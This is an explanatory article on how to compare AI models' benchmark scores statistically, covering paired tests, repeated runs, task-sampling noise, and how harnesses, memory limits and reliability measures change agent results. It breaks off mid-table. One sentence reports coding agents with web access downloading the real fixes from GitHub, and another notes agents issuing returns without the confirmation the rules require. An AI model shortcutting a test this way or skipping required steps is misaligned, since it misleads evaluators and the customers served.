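Someone choosing between models usually has one published score for each. CAISI (2026), the AI testing centre at NIST, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and reported SWE-bench Verified scores of 81 percent for GPT-5.5, 79 for Opus 4.6, 74 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 73 for GPT-5.4 mini. If each model attempted each of the 500 tasks once, the formula for two separate scores gives the five-point gap between Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a 95 percent margin of 5.2 points, so the gap is just short of significant. That formula is meant for models that attempt different tasks, so it doesn't suit these scores, which come from the same tasks.

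### Comparing results task by task

A paired comparison uses each task's two results together. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) lists pairs of models that attempted the same 250 SWE-bench tasks, with their scores and the share of tasks on which their results differ. OpenAI's o3 solved 58 percent and the later GPT-5 solved 66 percent, and their results differed on 17.6 percent of the tasks. Those three figures determine the whole table:

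| | GPT-5 solves | GPT-5 fails |
|---|---|---|
| o3 solves | 133 | 12 |
| o3 fails | 32 | 73 |

The 133 tasks that both models solved and the 73 that neither solved contribute nothing to the difference. GPT-5's lead of 20 tasks, or 8 points, comes entirely from the other 44, of which GPT-5 solved 32 and the other model solved 12. If the models were equally good, either would be equally likely to be the one that solved each of these tasks, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 4 times in 1,000. Statisticians call this calculation the sign test or, for pass-or-fail results, the exact McNemar test.

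The same counts give a confidence interval. If a is the share of tasks that only the first model solves and b the share that only the second solves, then

standard error of the difference = √((a + b − (a − b)²) / N)

The paired standard error here is 2.6 points, so GPT-5's lead has a 95 percent interval of 2.9 to 13.1 points. The unpaired formula gives a standard error of 4.3 points and an interval of −0.5 to 16.5, which includes zero. Some tasks are hard for both models, and the unpaired formula counts that shared difficulty as noise in each score, although it cancels out of the difference. Miller therefore describes the gain from pairing as free. The harness version changed along with the model, so the lead can't be attributed to the model alone.

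Leads of similar size can differ a lot as evidence, depending on how many tasks each agent solved that the other failed. *Terminal Agents* (2026) ran the same model in several harnesses on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. SWE-agent solved 25 tasks that OpenHands failed, and OpenHands solved 4 that SWE-agent failed. Equally good agents would produce a lead that large, 7 points, in about one in 10,000 comparisons. Between mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, the split was 23 to 11, a 4-point lead that chance would match or exceed about 6 times in 100. Even a small benchmark is enough to show which model is better when one is far ahead. On the 110 tasks of *GameEngineBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 solved 23 that GPT-5.5 at medium effort failed, and GPT-5.5 solved only one that Fable 5 failed.

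### A rule of thumb for the smallest visible lead

Published tables rarely include results for each task, so a reader has to estimate how often two models disagree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the noise for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. For models with similar scores, the total noise in the difference turned out to be highly predictable from the score itself. With one attempt per task,

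paired standard error ≈ √(p(1 − p) / N)

where p is the models' average score. This is the same as the standard error of one model's score, and it makes the estimate easy. For 500 tasks it is 2.2 points at a score of 50 percent and 1.8 points at 80 percent. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the smallest lead that reaches significance, which is about 4.4 points at 50 percent and 3.5 at 80 percent.

For Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rule gives a threshold of about 3.7 points, so the five-point gap probably reflects a real difference on this benchmark. The two-point gap above them and the one-point gap below them are too small to show a real difference.

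These thresholds apply to the observed lead. For 80 percent power, the true lead must be larger, 5.0 points at a score of 80 percent and 6.3 points at 50 percent. When the agents share tasks, the rule of sixteen in effect becomes a rule of eight, so detecting a 5-point lead at a score of 80 percent takes about 512 shared tasks instead of 1,024 tasks per agent.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model of task difficulty. Suppose two models have the same chance u of solving any given task, and u varies across tasks according to a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. This distribution is U-shaped, so u is near 0 or 1 for most tasks. The probability that exactly one of the two models solves a task is 2u(1 − u). This averages p(1 − p) across tasks, and putting that average into the paired formula gives the rule. The same distribution also predicts that an agent scoring 34 percent on 500 tasks will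 vary by 1.5 points between runs, which matches DeepSWE-preview's ten runs in the R2E-Gym harness.

Real pairs of models on SWE-bench seem to disagree somewhat less than the rule predicts. It predicts that o3 and GPT-5 would differ on 24 percent of tasks, but they differed on 17.6 percent. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it predicts about 18 percent, and *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* reports 12 percent. This may be partly because there are tasks that no model solves, which Wang suggests treating separately. The rule also fails on multiple-choice tests when models score close to chance. It is useful for reading a table of scores, but counting the disagreements is better when the results for each task are available.

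### What repeated runs add to a comparison

When models attempt a task more than once, the noise in their difference splits into the same two parts as the noise in a single score. Let x be a model's chance of solving a task, as before. With K attempts per task by each of models A and B,

variance of the difference = (variance of (x_A − x_B) + average luck variance / K) / N

The first term is task-sampling noise. It is large if A is much better on some tasks and B on others, because a different draw of tasks could then contain a different mix of the two. The second term is run-to-run noise, which comes from the luck variance on each task, x_A(1 − x_A) + x_B(1 − x_B). Only the second term shrinks with more attempts.

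Wang also finds that when two models are compared, run-to-run noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of tasks. Models learn from similar data by similar methods, so models with similar scores tend to do badly on the same tasks, and x_A − x_B varies little from task to task. Averaging over runs can therefore remove much of the noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, a lead must be about 11 points to show that one model is better in an unpaired comparison with one attempt per problem. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

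The gain can change a conclusion. In Wang's example from a training curve, which tracks a model's score as training continues, the more sensitive analysis raises the z-score of a difference (the difference divided by its standard error) from 1.7 to 3.5. If there were no real difference, chance alone would produce a z-score of at least 1.7 in either direction about 9 times in 100, and one of at least 3.5 about 5 times in 10,000.

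For SWE-bench Verified, the project's website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives figures from 150 training checkpoints, which are versions of models saved during training. The paired standard error is 1.9 points with one attempt per task, and the task-sampling part of it is only 0.22. The smallest visible lead at each number of attempts follows:

| Attempts per task by each model | Smallest visible lead |
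|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 0.9 points |
| Unlimited | 0.4 points |

Increasing the number of attempts from one to five lowers the threshold by two points, and increasing it from twenty to infinity lowers it by half a point. Once the remaining noise comes mostly from the choice of tasks, only more tasks can reduce it. The floor of 0.4 points is probably too low for models from different companies, because their strengths are likely to differ more than those of checkpoints. The figures also include no correction for tasks that share a repository.

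Repeated runs improve the precision of a single model's score much less. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. About 80 percent of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14 percent. This is compatible with Wang's result, because the differences in problem difficulty that cause most of the uncertainty in a single score mostly cancel in a paired comparison.

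The balance between the two kinds of noise also depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that most of the noise in comparisons came from run-to-run variation at temperature 0.8 and from task sampling at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 and could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking, even with five runs and paired comparisons.

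Averaging over many attempts can also reveal differences that don't matter. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 60 percent chance of answering each question on a true-or-false test correctly, and model B has a 61 percent chance. Enough attempts will show that B is better, but if each model answers many times and submits its most common answer, both score 100 percent. In another example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a higher average than a model with a 10 percent chance on every problem. If a reliable checker can pick out correct answers, the second model will eventually solve every problem, while the first will still solve only half. A statistically significant difference in average success therefore doesn't establish that the difference is large enough to matter, or that average success is the right measure to compare.

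### Why one error bar per model is not enough

The standard error of the difference between two models' scores depends on how correlated their results are. Leaderboards that show uncertainty usually give each model one error bar, which cannot show this correlation. Suppose every model's score has a standard error of 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference between two models is then 2.5 points if their results are uncorrelated, 1.8 if the correlation is 0.5 and 1.1 if it is 0.8. A new version of a model might have a correlation of 0.8 with the old version and 0.5 with a competitor. A 3-point lead would then be significant over the old version but not over the competitor.

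Wang notes that the unpaired errors in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models are too wide for comparing models and add no information, since anyone can calculate them from the score. Wang wants leaderboard operators to measure and publish the noise for every pair of models, or to release results for each task so that others can do so.

Where such results exist, the ranking is often finer than the data can support. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) applied the exact McNemar test to the top thirty entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and found no significant difference between any two entries up to five ranks apart. The median gap between neighbours was one task, while the median number of tasks that only one of them solved was 61. For a significant difference, the higher entry would need to solve about 39 of those 61 tasks and the lower entry 22. That is a lead of 17 tasks, or 3.4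 points, close to the rule of thumb's figure for a score of 80 percent. The result doesn't show that all thirty entries are equally good, because small gaps between neighbours add up over many ranks.

Larger benchmarks help, but some models in a ranking are too close for any practical benchmark to separate. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine neighbouring pairs were too close for the test to distinguish reliably, rising to six after a correction for questions on the same subject.

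Testing many pairs also creates false positives. In 29 comparisons of equally good agents, a test with a 5 percent error rate would produce one or two false positives on average. *Terminal Agents* used Holm's correction, which raises each p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large between equal agents) to account for the number of comparisons. With 12 comparisons, the p-value for the 4-point lead rose from 0.058 to 0.40. The p-value for the 7-point lead rose from 0.0001 to 0.0011, so that lead remained statistically significant. A buyer who decided beforehand to compare only two particular agents wouldn't need the correction.

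### These tasks or tasks like them

A claim that one model is better can refer to the tasks in the benchmark or to all potential tasks like them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report that NIST released in February 2026 as AI 800-3, call these two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The best estimate of both may be the same average score, but the standard errors differ:

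benchmark accuracy: √(average of x(1 − x) / (N × K))

generalized accuracy: √((variance of x + average of x(1 − x) / K) / N)

Unlimited attempts at each task would eliminate the variation in scores due to luck, but not the variation due to the choice of tasks. Measuring the variation due to luck requires at least two attempts at some tasks, because one result per task is not enough to separate it from other variation.

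Confusing the two targets produces large errors. Zhou and colleagues calculated the interval an evaluator would get by pooling five runs on their 99 problems into 495 results and applying the ordinary formula. It was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should have been for a claim about the same 99 problems.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three question-answering benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, Global-MMLU Lite and GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions. NIST reports that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

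An invented example shows how this can happen. Models A and B each attempt 100 tasks, 100 times per task. On 55 of the tasks, A succeeds 70 percent of the time and B 50 percent, and on the other 45 the rates are reversed. A therefore scores 61 percent and B 59. With so many attempts, chance has little effect on these scores. The 95 percent interval for A's lead on these tasks is 0.7 to 3.3 points, so A is better on this benchmark. But the lead depends on the 55-to-45 split, and another 100 tasks of the same kind could easily split the other way. The interval for A's lead on tasks in general is −2.1 to 6.1 points, which includes zero.

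### What mixed models add and assume

Keller and colleagues also estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model. This is a statistical model that gives each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimates them all together. CAISI used a close relative of it in the DeepSeek evaluation, with the equation

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the system's ability and δ the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50 percent. A mixed model adds the assumption that the difficulties come from a common distribution, normally a bell curve. Every system's results then help to estimate how hard each question is, and the intervals for generalized accuracy become narrower. In NIST's comparison, they were narrower than the intervals from repeated attempts alone, and the estimates themselves were similar.

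The method also separates a system's inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. The tested systems averaged roughly 83 percent on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, systems answered each question more consistently, but their results varied more from one question to another. An evaluator who can afford more data would therefore gain more from new questions on the table problems, and relatively more from repeated attempts on the logic problems.

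The extra precision depends on the statistical model's assumptions. In CAISI's version, a more able system has a better chance on every question, so no system can have a special weakness. SWE-bench data fit this assumption poorly. On Wang's website, results on 24 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks are negatively correlated with the checkpoints' overall quality. Some of that could be luck, but Wang also cites earlier work in which this kind of difficulty model performed badly. NIST acknowledges that mixed models need more assumptions than simple averages, but says evaluators can check some of them against the data. Checking them matters more for agent benchmarks, because the three benchmarks in the NIST report are question-and-answer tests.

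A difficulty model can also combine several benchmarks. CAISI put its results on one scale, where a 200-point lead means three times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, with margins of under 30 points each. This is a clear difference, although the two models were too close to separate on SWE-bench Verified, where the gap was two points. The 51-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) and GPT-5.4 mini (749) is less clear, because it has a margin of about 54 points if their errors are independent. The combined scale measures general ability, though, and depends on CAISI's choice of benchmarks and its equal weighting of five subject areas. A team that only wants to fix Python bugs may care more about the SWE-bench result.

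### Whether task-sampling noise should count

Researchers disagree about which target should be the default. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, argues for treating the benchmark as fixed when the claim is about the benchmark itself, including when two models are compared on the same problems. Anyone who repeats the evaluation will use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty are not a source of error. As an extreme example, Ye describes a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. It scores exactly 50 percent every time, but the usual formula still gives a nonzero error for that score.

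It is also doubtful that benchmark problems are a random draw from a population. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent LeetCode problems available, so their benchmark is a complete record of one period rather than a sample. SWE-bench Verified is not a random sample of the world's programming work either.

Messing (2026) argues instead, in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, that almost all claims from evaluations are meant to extend beyond the tasks used. Several organisations publish intervals that reflect only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. OpenAI does this in its system cards and warns there that the method can make intervals too narrow. Terminal-Bench 2.0 also does this for its 89 tasks, an approach Wang calls incorrect. When Messing recalculated that leaderboard's intervals, the number of neighbouring pairs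 that were clearly separated fell from 4 of 16 to none. But the new intervals account for changes in harness as well as tasks, so the result does not isolate the effect of task sampling.

Messing's position seems right for most readers of a leaderboard. They want to know which model will do better on work that the benchmark doesn't contain, and an interval that ignores the choice of tasks is too narrow for that. The wider interval, which accounts for that choice, is only approximate because the tasks weren't truly drawn at random, but this doesn't justify using the narrower one. Benchmark accuracy is the right target for checking whether someone else can reproduce a score, or whether a new version of an agent has changed on a fixed set of regression tests.

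The dispute over whether to count task-sampling noise matters more for single scores than for comparisons. In Wang's SWE-bench Verified data, the standard error of one model's score is 2.2 points with that noise and about 1.3 without it. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints, with one attempt per task, is 1.9 points either way. The two sides would reach different conclusions about a comparison mainly after many runs, or when the models have very different strengths.

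Both sides can also define the model too narrowly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences. The figure was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models judged across harnesses. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the figure for models by less than 0.1, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from testing so few harnesses.

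## How hardware limits and agent software change the score

Both the harness and the computer an agent works on affect its score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, the agent installs packages, runs tests and starts other programs inside a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a server's memory and processor time. If that share is too small, the agent can fail a task even when its approach is sound.

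Anthropic's engineers found that their Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6 percent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of which had nothing to do with the model's ability. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, February 2026) explains the cause and describes an experiment that measured its effect.

### Memory limits on Terminal-Bench

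Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount of memory and processor time for each task, but the software that runs containers has two settings for each resource: the guaranteed allocation, which the server reserves for the container, and the kill limit, at which the server shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, which left no room for a brief spike. Suppose the recommendation is 2 gigabytes of memory, and the agent's program normally needs 1.8 but briefly needs 2.2 while it unpacks a file. A kill limit of 2 gigabytes would end the attempt, while a limit of 6 would let it continue. The official leaderboard used a different provider, whose containers could briefly exceed their allocation.

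To measure the effect, Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended hardware limits to no limits. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8 percent under strict enforcement to 2.1 percent at three times the recommended limits, a statistically significant drop (p < 0.001). The success rate changed little, and the difference was within noise (p = 0.40). Most of the attempts that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway.

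When the resource limit was raised beyond three times the recommendation, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4. Attempts saved from a crash could account for at most 1.6 points of that gain. The rest presumably came from attempts that had failed under the tighter limit without an infrastructure error. Going from strict limits to none raised success by 6 points in total (p < 0.01).

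The extra memory makes a difference in one task, bn-fit-modify, where the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing Python's usual data science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under tight limits the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other AI models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory.

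Tight limits therefore favor agents that use few resources, and loose limits favor agents that make good use of heavy tools. Changing only the limits could reverse the ranking of two models on such tasks. Both settings are legitimate, and a team whose agents run on small cloud machines would learn more from the strict one. But they measure somewhat different abilities, whereas extra memory, up to three times the recommended amount, mostly prevents crashes.

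Anthropic also varied the memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. Scores rose steadily with memory but were only 1.54 points higher at five times the baseline. A smaller effect makes sense because SWE-bench tasks need less memory. The 1.54-point difference is also close to the smallest the experiment could detect. If results varied by chance as much as in the KTH experiment, where the mean of p(1 − p) was about 0.11, the difference between two averages of 2,270 attempts would have a standard error of about 1 point. The steady rise suggests a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

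### The advice to doubt leads under 3 points

Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know the set-ups match. On Terminal-Bench, scores differed by just under 2 points across the moderate range of memory settings, and ordinary sampling error adds another 1 to 2 points.

Both numbers can vary. The 2 points come from one benchmark, and chance may account for some of them. The gap between the extreme settings was 6 points on that benchmark and about 1.5 on SWE-bench. The allowance for sampling error is large enough only with a lot of data. At a score of 50 percent, a 95 percent margin of 2 points requires about 2,400 attempts, or 27 runs of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. With five runs, the same formula gives a margin of 4.6 points.

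Matching the set-ups also doesn't make a small lead significant. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task on identical machines, two agents scoring near 80 percent must differ by about 3.5 points for the lead to be significant. A reader who suspects that one agent had five times the memory could add the 1.54 points, for a threshold of about 5. The two amounts add directly because the memory effect is a fixed shift that may favor the leader in full. An evaluator who runs both agents many times on the same machines can establish a lead of less than 3 points. Anthropic's figure is a reasonable default for SWE-bench but looks too lenient for Terminal-Bench, where both sources of error are larger.

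### The same model in different harnesses

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two configurations of one harness on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The main model was the open-weight Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In the control configuration, the model received the full transcript of its work at every step, and the attempt ended when the transcript no longer fit in the context window (the amount of text the model can read at once). The other configuration began shortening older command outputs once the window was half full, and prompted the model to try something else when it kept repeating a failing command.

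| Context window | Solved with full transcript | Solved with shortening | Solved only with full transcript | Solved only with shortening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 | 9 | 20 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 | 10 | 9 |

The harness change raised the score by 17 points in the smallest window and did not raise it in the largest. Lewis made only one attempt per task in each configuration, but a split of 34 to 5 is far too uneven to be due to chance. A stricter test that treated each repository as one observation was not significant after correction, though it had little power with at most 12 repositories. Three other models also solved more tasks with shortening in the smallest window, including Devstral, which went from 22 to 53.

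*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) supports the same explanation. In harnesses that did not manage the transcript, the share of SWE-bench attempts that overflowed the context window fell from 78.7 to 8.7 percent as the window grew. Managing the transcript also helped less with larger windows. Many current models can read up to a million tokens, so Lewis's 17 points are not a typical harness effect.

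When the window is large, the harness seems to affect cost more than success. *HarnessTax* (Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, and the evaluation company Arena, tested seven models in three harnesses. Changing the harness hardly affected success rates, but the cost of reaching the same quality differed by up to a factor of five. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 100 tasks with newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A bare harness with a command line and no system prompt did about as well as Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, which easily cost twice as much to run. The products send thousands of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step.

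A hundred tasks are too few to rule out a difference of several points, and a comparison without repeated runs can't separate the harness's effect from luck. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and compared the effect of changing the harness or model with that of rerunning the same setup. On the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks they could run, a rerun typically changed the result on 13 percent of tasks, as did a change of harness. A change of model altered 26 percent. On 445 easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, with a 90 percent interval of −0.9 to 1.2.

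Some pairings were exceptions, and they show that a harness that is better for one model can be worse for another. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. When a response reaches the length limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. 34 OpenCode attempts ended at the limit, and all but one of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs.

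Agents that operate a computer through its screen can be much more sensitive. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same 55 desktop tasks through two action interfaces, which differ in how the model must write a click or a keystroke. Kimi K3 scored 88 percent with separate functions for each action and 33 percent with a single general function. Qwen3.8 Flash Next scored 29 percent with separate functions and 82 percent with the single one, so the ranking reversed. On one task, Qwen wrote each coordinate as a list instead of a plain number. The harness rejected the command three times without explaining the error, and the attempt scored zero without the agent having clicked anything. When Zhao and colleagues had the harness return error messages, the model corrected the vast majority of its format errors.

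Many of these large effects have a cause like the one in the memory experiment. A full context window, a cut-off response or a rejected command ends an attempt the model might have completed. An evaluator can look for such causes by counting how many attempts ended in each way.

Outside coding, *OfficePrism* (2026) tested ten models in five harnesses on office work. The median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 8.6 points, and the largest was 15.4. Noise would produce some gap even if the harnesses were equally good, because the highest and lowest of five scores would differ by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. For noise alone to produce the median gap, its standard deviation would have to be 3.7 points. That is more than twice the noise in the KTH runs, but noise varies between benchmarks.

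Researchers disagree about whether the harness matters as much as the model. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a statistical analysis of scores across many benchmarks put the best and worst models 45 points apart and the best and worst harnesses 9 points apart. *How good is your harness?* (ICML 2026) concludes that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. The answer depends on which models and harnesses are compared, since adding one weak model widens the range between models. The Harbor analysis also uses a single effect for each harness across all models, which averages out the reversals that Liu and Han found. Even a 9-point range between harnesses is large for a buyer choosing between two leading models 3 points apart.

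### Why repeated runs do not reveal the error

A fixed set-up shifts every run by the same amount, and averaging does not remove this systematic error. Suppose an agent would score 60 percent without memory limits and 54 percent with strict ones, and its runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Ten runs under strict limits give an average near 54 with a 95 percent margin of 0.9 points. A hundred runs reduce the margin to 0.3, but a reader still could not tell from the spread of the runs that the same agent would score 60 on a server without those limits.

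Logs can show only part of the effect of hardware limits. An infrastructure error rate of 5.8 percent is a reason to inspect the servers, but it would not have predicted the gain in score beyond three times the recommended memory, because most of that gain did not come from fewer crashes. Anthropic had to change the limits and run the agent again to find it.

Repeated runs are still necessary when the set-up changes. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the best and worst harnesses were only 0.2 points apart. When they repeated the test, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points lower than OpenCode, a significant difference (p = 0.024 after correction). The second run alone would have suggested a harness effect, but over both runs the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

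Repeating runs also helps if the set-up varies between them. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, though they did not measure this. Ten runs in one afternoon could all share the same shift. Spreading them over several days turns part of that shift into random error, which averaging can reduce.

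### What a published score should disclose

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites SWE-bench Verified scores that differ between harnesses by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. It argues that a score can't support a comparison of models unless the harness is named. Lewis asks evaluators to report the model, the harness, the tools, what the model can see of its earlier work, the context and time limits, and the rule for choosing the final answer. The memory experiment suggests also reporting the guaranteed memory allocation and the kill limit as separate figures.

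Reporting only the harness's name leaves out how it was connected to the benchmark, which can change the score. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal adapter and 73.4 percent with a full one. Network access also matters. In Liu and Han's own early runs with web access, 71 percent of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts downloaded the real fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and blocked the network.

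The research group Epoch AI publishes most of these details on its SWE-bench Verified page, including the tools, the token limits and the absence of network access. It uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its servers. It found that omitting them would have changed one model's score on another leaderboard by only 0.1 points. According to the page's version history, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, containers and token limits together in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. It then re-evaluated key models and dropped older results from its default graph.

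Anthropic recommends that benchmark developers set the kill limit high enough to absorb brief spikes, but low enough that scores at the guaranteed allocation and at the limit stay within noise of each other. For Terminal-Bench, a limit of three times the recommended memory passed this test. The test is weak when there are few runs, because almost any two settings will then be within noise of each other. Liu and Han use a stricter test, which requires the whole interval for the difference to lie inside a stated bound, such as 2 points either way, so a small experiment can't pass just because it is imprecise.

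Disclosure lets readers see that two set-ups differ, but it doesn't correct the scores. Correcting them requires running the agents in matching set-ups, and the right match depends on the question. A common harness shows how models compare in that harness, but it can penalise a model whose developer trained it for a different one. Testing each model in its developer's own harness shows what a customer of that product would get. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports both kinds of test on Terminal-Bench where possible. Its common harness summarises the transcript when fewer than 8,000 tokens of context remain. The evaluators raised that threshold to 131,000 for Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6 after seeing attempts in which the summary came too late to leave room for another step, and they published the change with the results.

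## Average success and dependable success in customer-service agents

An airline that lets an agent change bookings needs the agent to be consistent as well as successful on average. If two customers make the same request, the agent should handle both correctly. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) tested agents on the same tasks repeatedly. They worked at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents.

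In each τ-bench task, a language model plays a customer, and the agent must handle the customer's request while following the company's written rules. The agent uses tools to read and change the company's database. In one retail task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper ones. The rules allow only one return or exchange per order, so the customer chooses whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one correct final state and checks that the agent mentioned both $54.04 and $41.64.

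The check passes some agents that break the rules, such as one that issues the return without asking the customer to confirm. The retail tasks also depend less on the rules than their design suggests. When Yao and colleagues removed the rules from the agent's instructions, GPT-4o's score fell only from 61.2 to 56.8 percent. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more complicated, it fell from 33.2 to 10.8 percent.

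GPT-4o, the best model tested, averaged 61 percent on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, was below 25 percent. Pass^8 would have been 61 percent if GPT-4o had always solved the same 61 percent of tasks and failed the rest, and 2 percent if it had had a 61 percent chance on every task. The simulated customer words the request differently each time, so pass^8 also reflects how well the agent copes with different conversations.

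Sierra has since made the benchmark harder. τ²-bench added telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools. *DuplexWorld* (2026) cites a drop of 18 to 25 points when agents had to guide the customer instead of acting alone. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added voice conversations and tests that use large collections of company documents, and it corrected errors in the older tasks. Its banking test comes from *τ-Knowledge* (2026), by Shi, Zytek and colleagues. In a post comparing Claude Opus 4.7 with its predecessor, Sierra put the room for improvement on that test at about 63 points, which implies that the best average score was about 37 percent.

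Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3 percent, Grok 4.6 at 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5. These scores would be too close to rank even if the test had 500 tasks. The averages also don't measure dependability. An agent that averages 51.3 percent could have a pass^8 anywhere from 0.5 to 51.3 percent.

### Two agents with the same average

Suppose a steady agent always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and always fails the rest, while a variable agent has an 80 percent chance of solving each task.

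| | Steady agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| All eight attempts succeed (pass^8) | 80% | 16.8% |
| At least one of three attempts succeeds (pass@3) | 80% | 99.2% |
| Tasks on which two runs disagree | 0% | 32% |

Suppose two customer-service agents each average 80% on a benchmark. The consistent agent always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the variable agent has an independent 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Their pass^8, the average chance of solving a task on all eight of eight attempts, is 80% for the consistent agent and 0.8⁸, or about 17%, for the variable one. One run can't distinguish the two agents, but two runs can, because the variable agent's results will change on about a third of the tasks.

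If every customer asks once, both agents fail one customer in five. The steady agent is still better for unattended use, because the company can find out which requests it fails, send those to staff, and let the agent handle the rest without supervision. The variable agent could fail on any request, so the company can't divide requests this way.

The variable agent is better when it can retry and its results can be checked. Suppose each agent gets up to three attempts, and a checker approves every correct result and one in ten wrong ones. The variable agent then delivers a correct result on 97.0 percent of tasks and a wrong one on 2.4 percent, and staff handle the remaining 0.6 percent. The steady agent still delivers a correct result on only 80 percent. If the checker judges each attempt independently, it also approves wrong results from the steady agent on 5.4 percent of tasks, because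 each retry gives the checker another chance to make a mistake.

Retries suit coding better than customer service. A developer can discard a bad fix, but an agent that has refunded the wrong customer can't simply start again. Yao and colleagues excluded methods that learn from failed attempts because a real agent gets only one chance to serve the customer. A company could allow retries by having the agent work on a copy of the database and applying the changes only after checking them.

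### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides four dimensions of reliability, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, into twelve measures. The preprint covered 14 models and, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), more than 500 benchmark runs. The final version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers tested the models on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 general assistant tasks that often require browsing the web.

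| Dimension | What the researchers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
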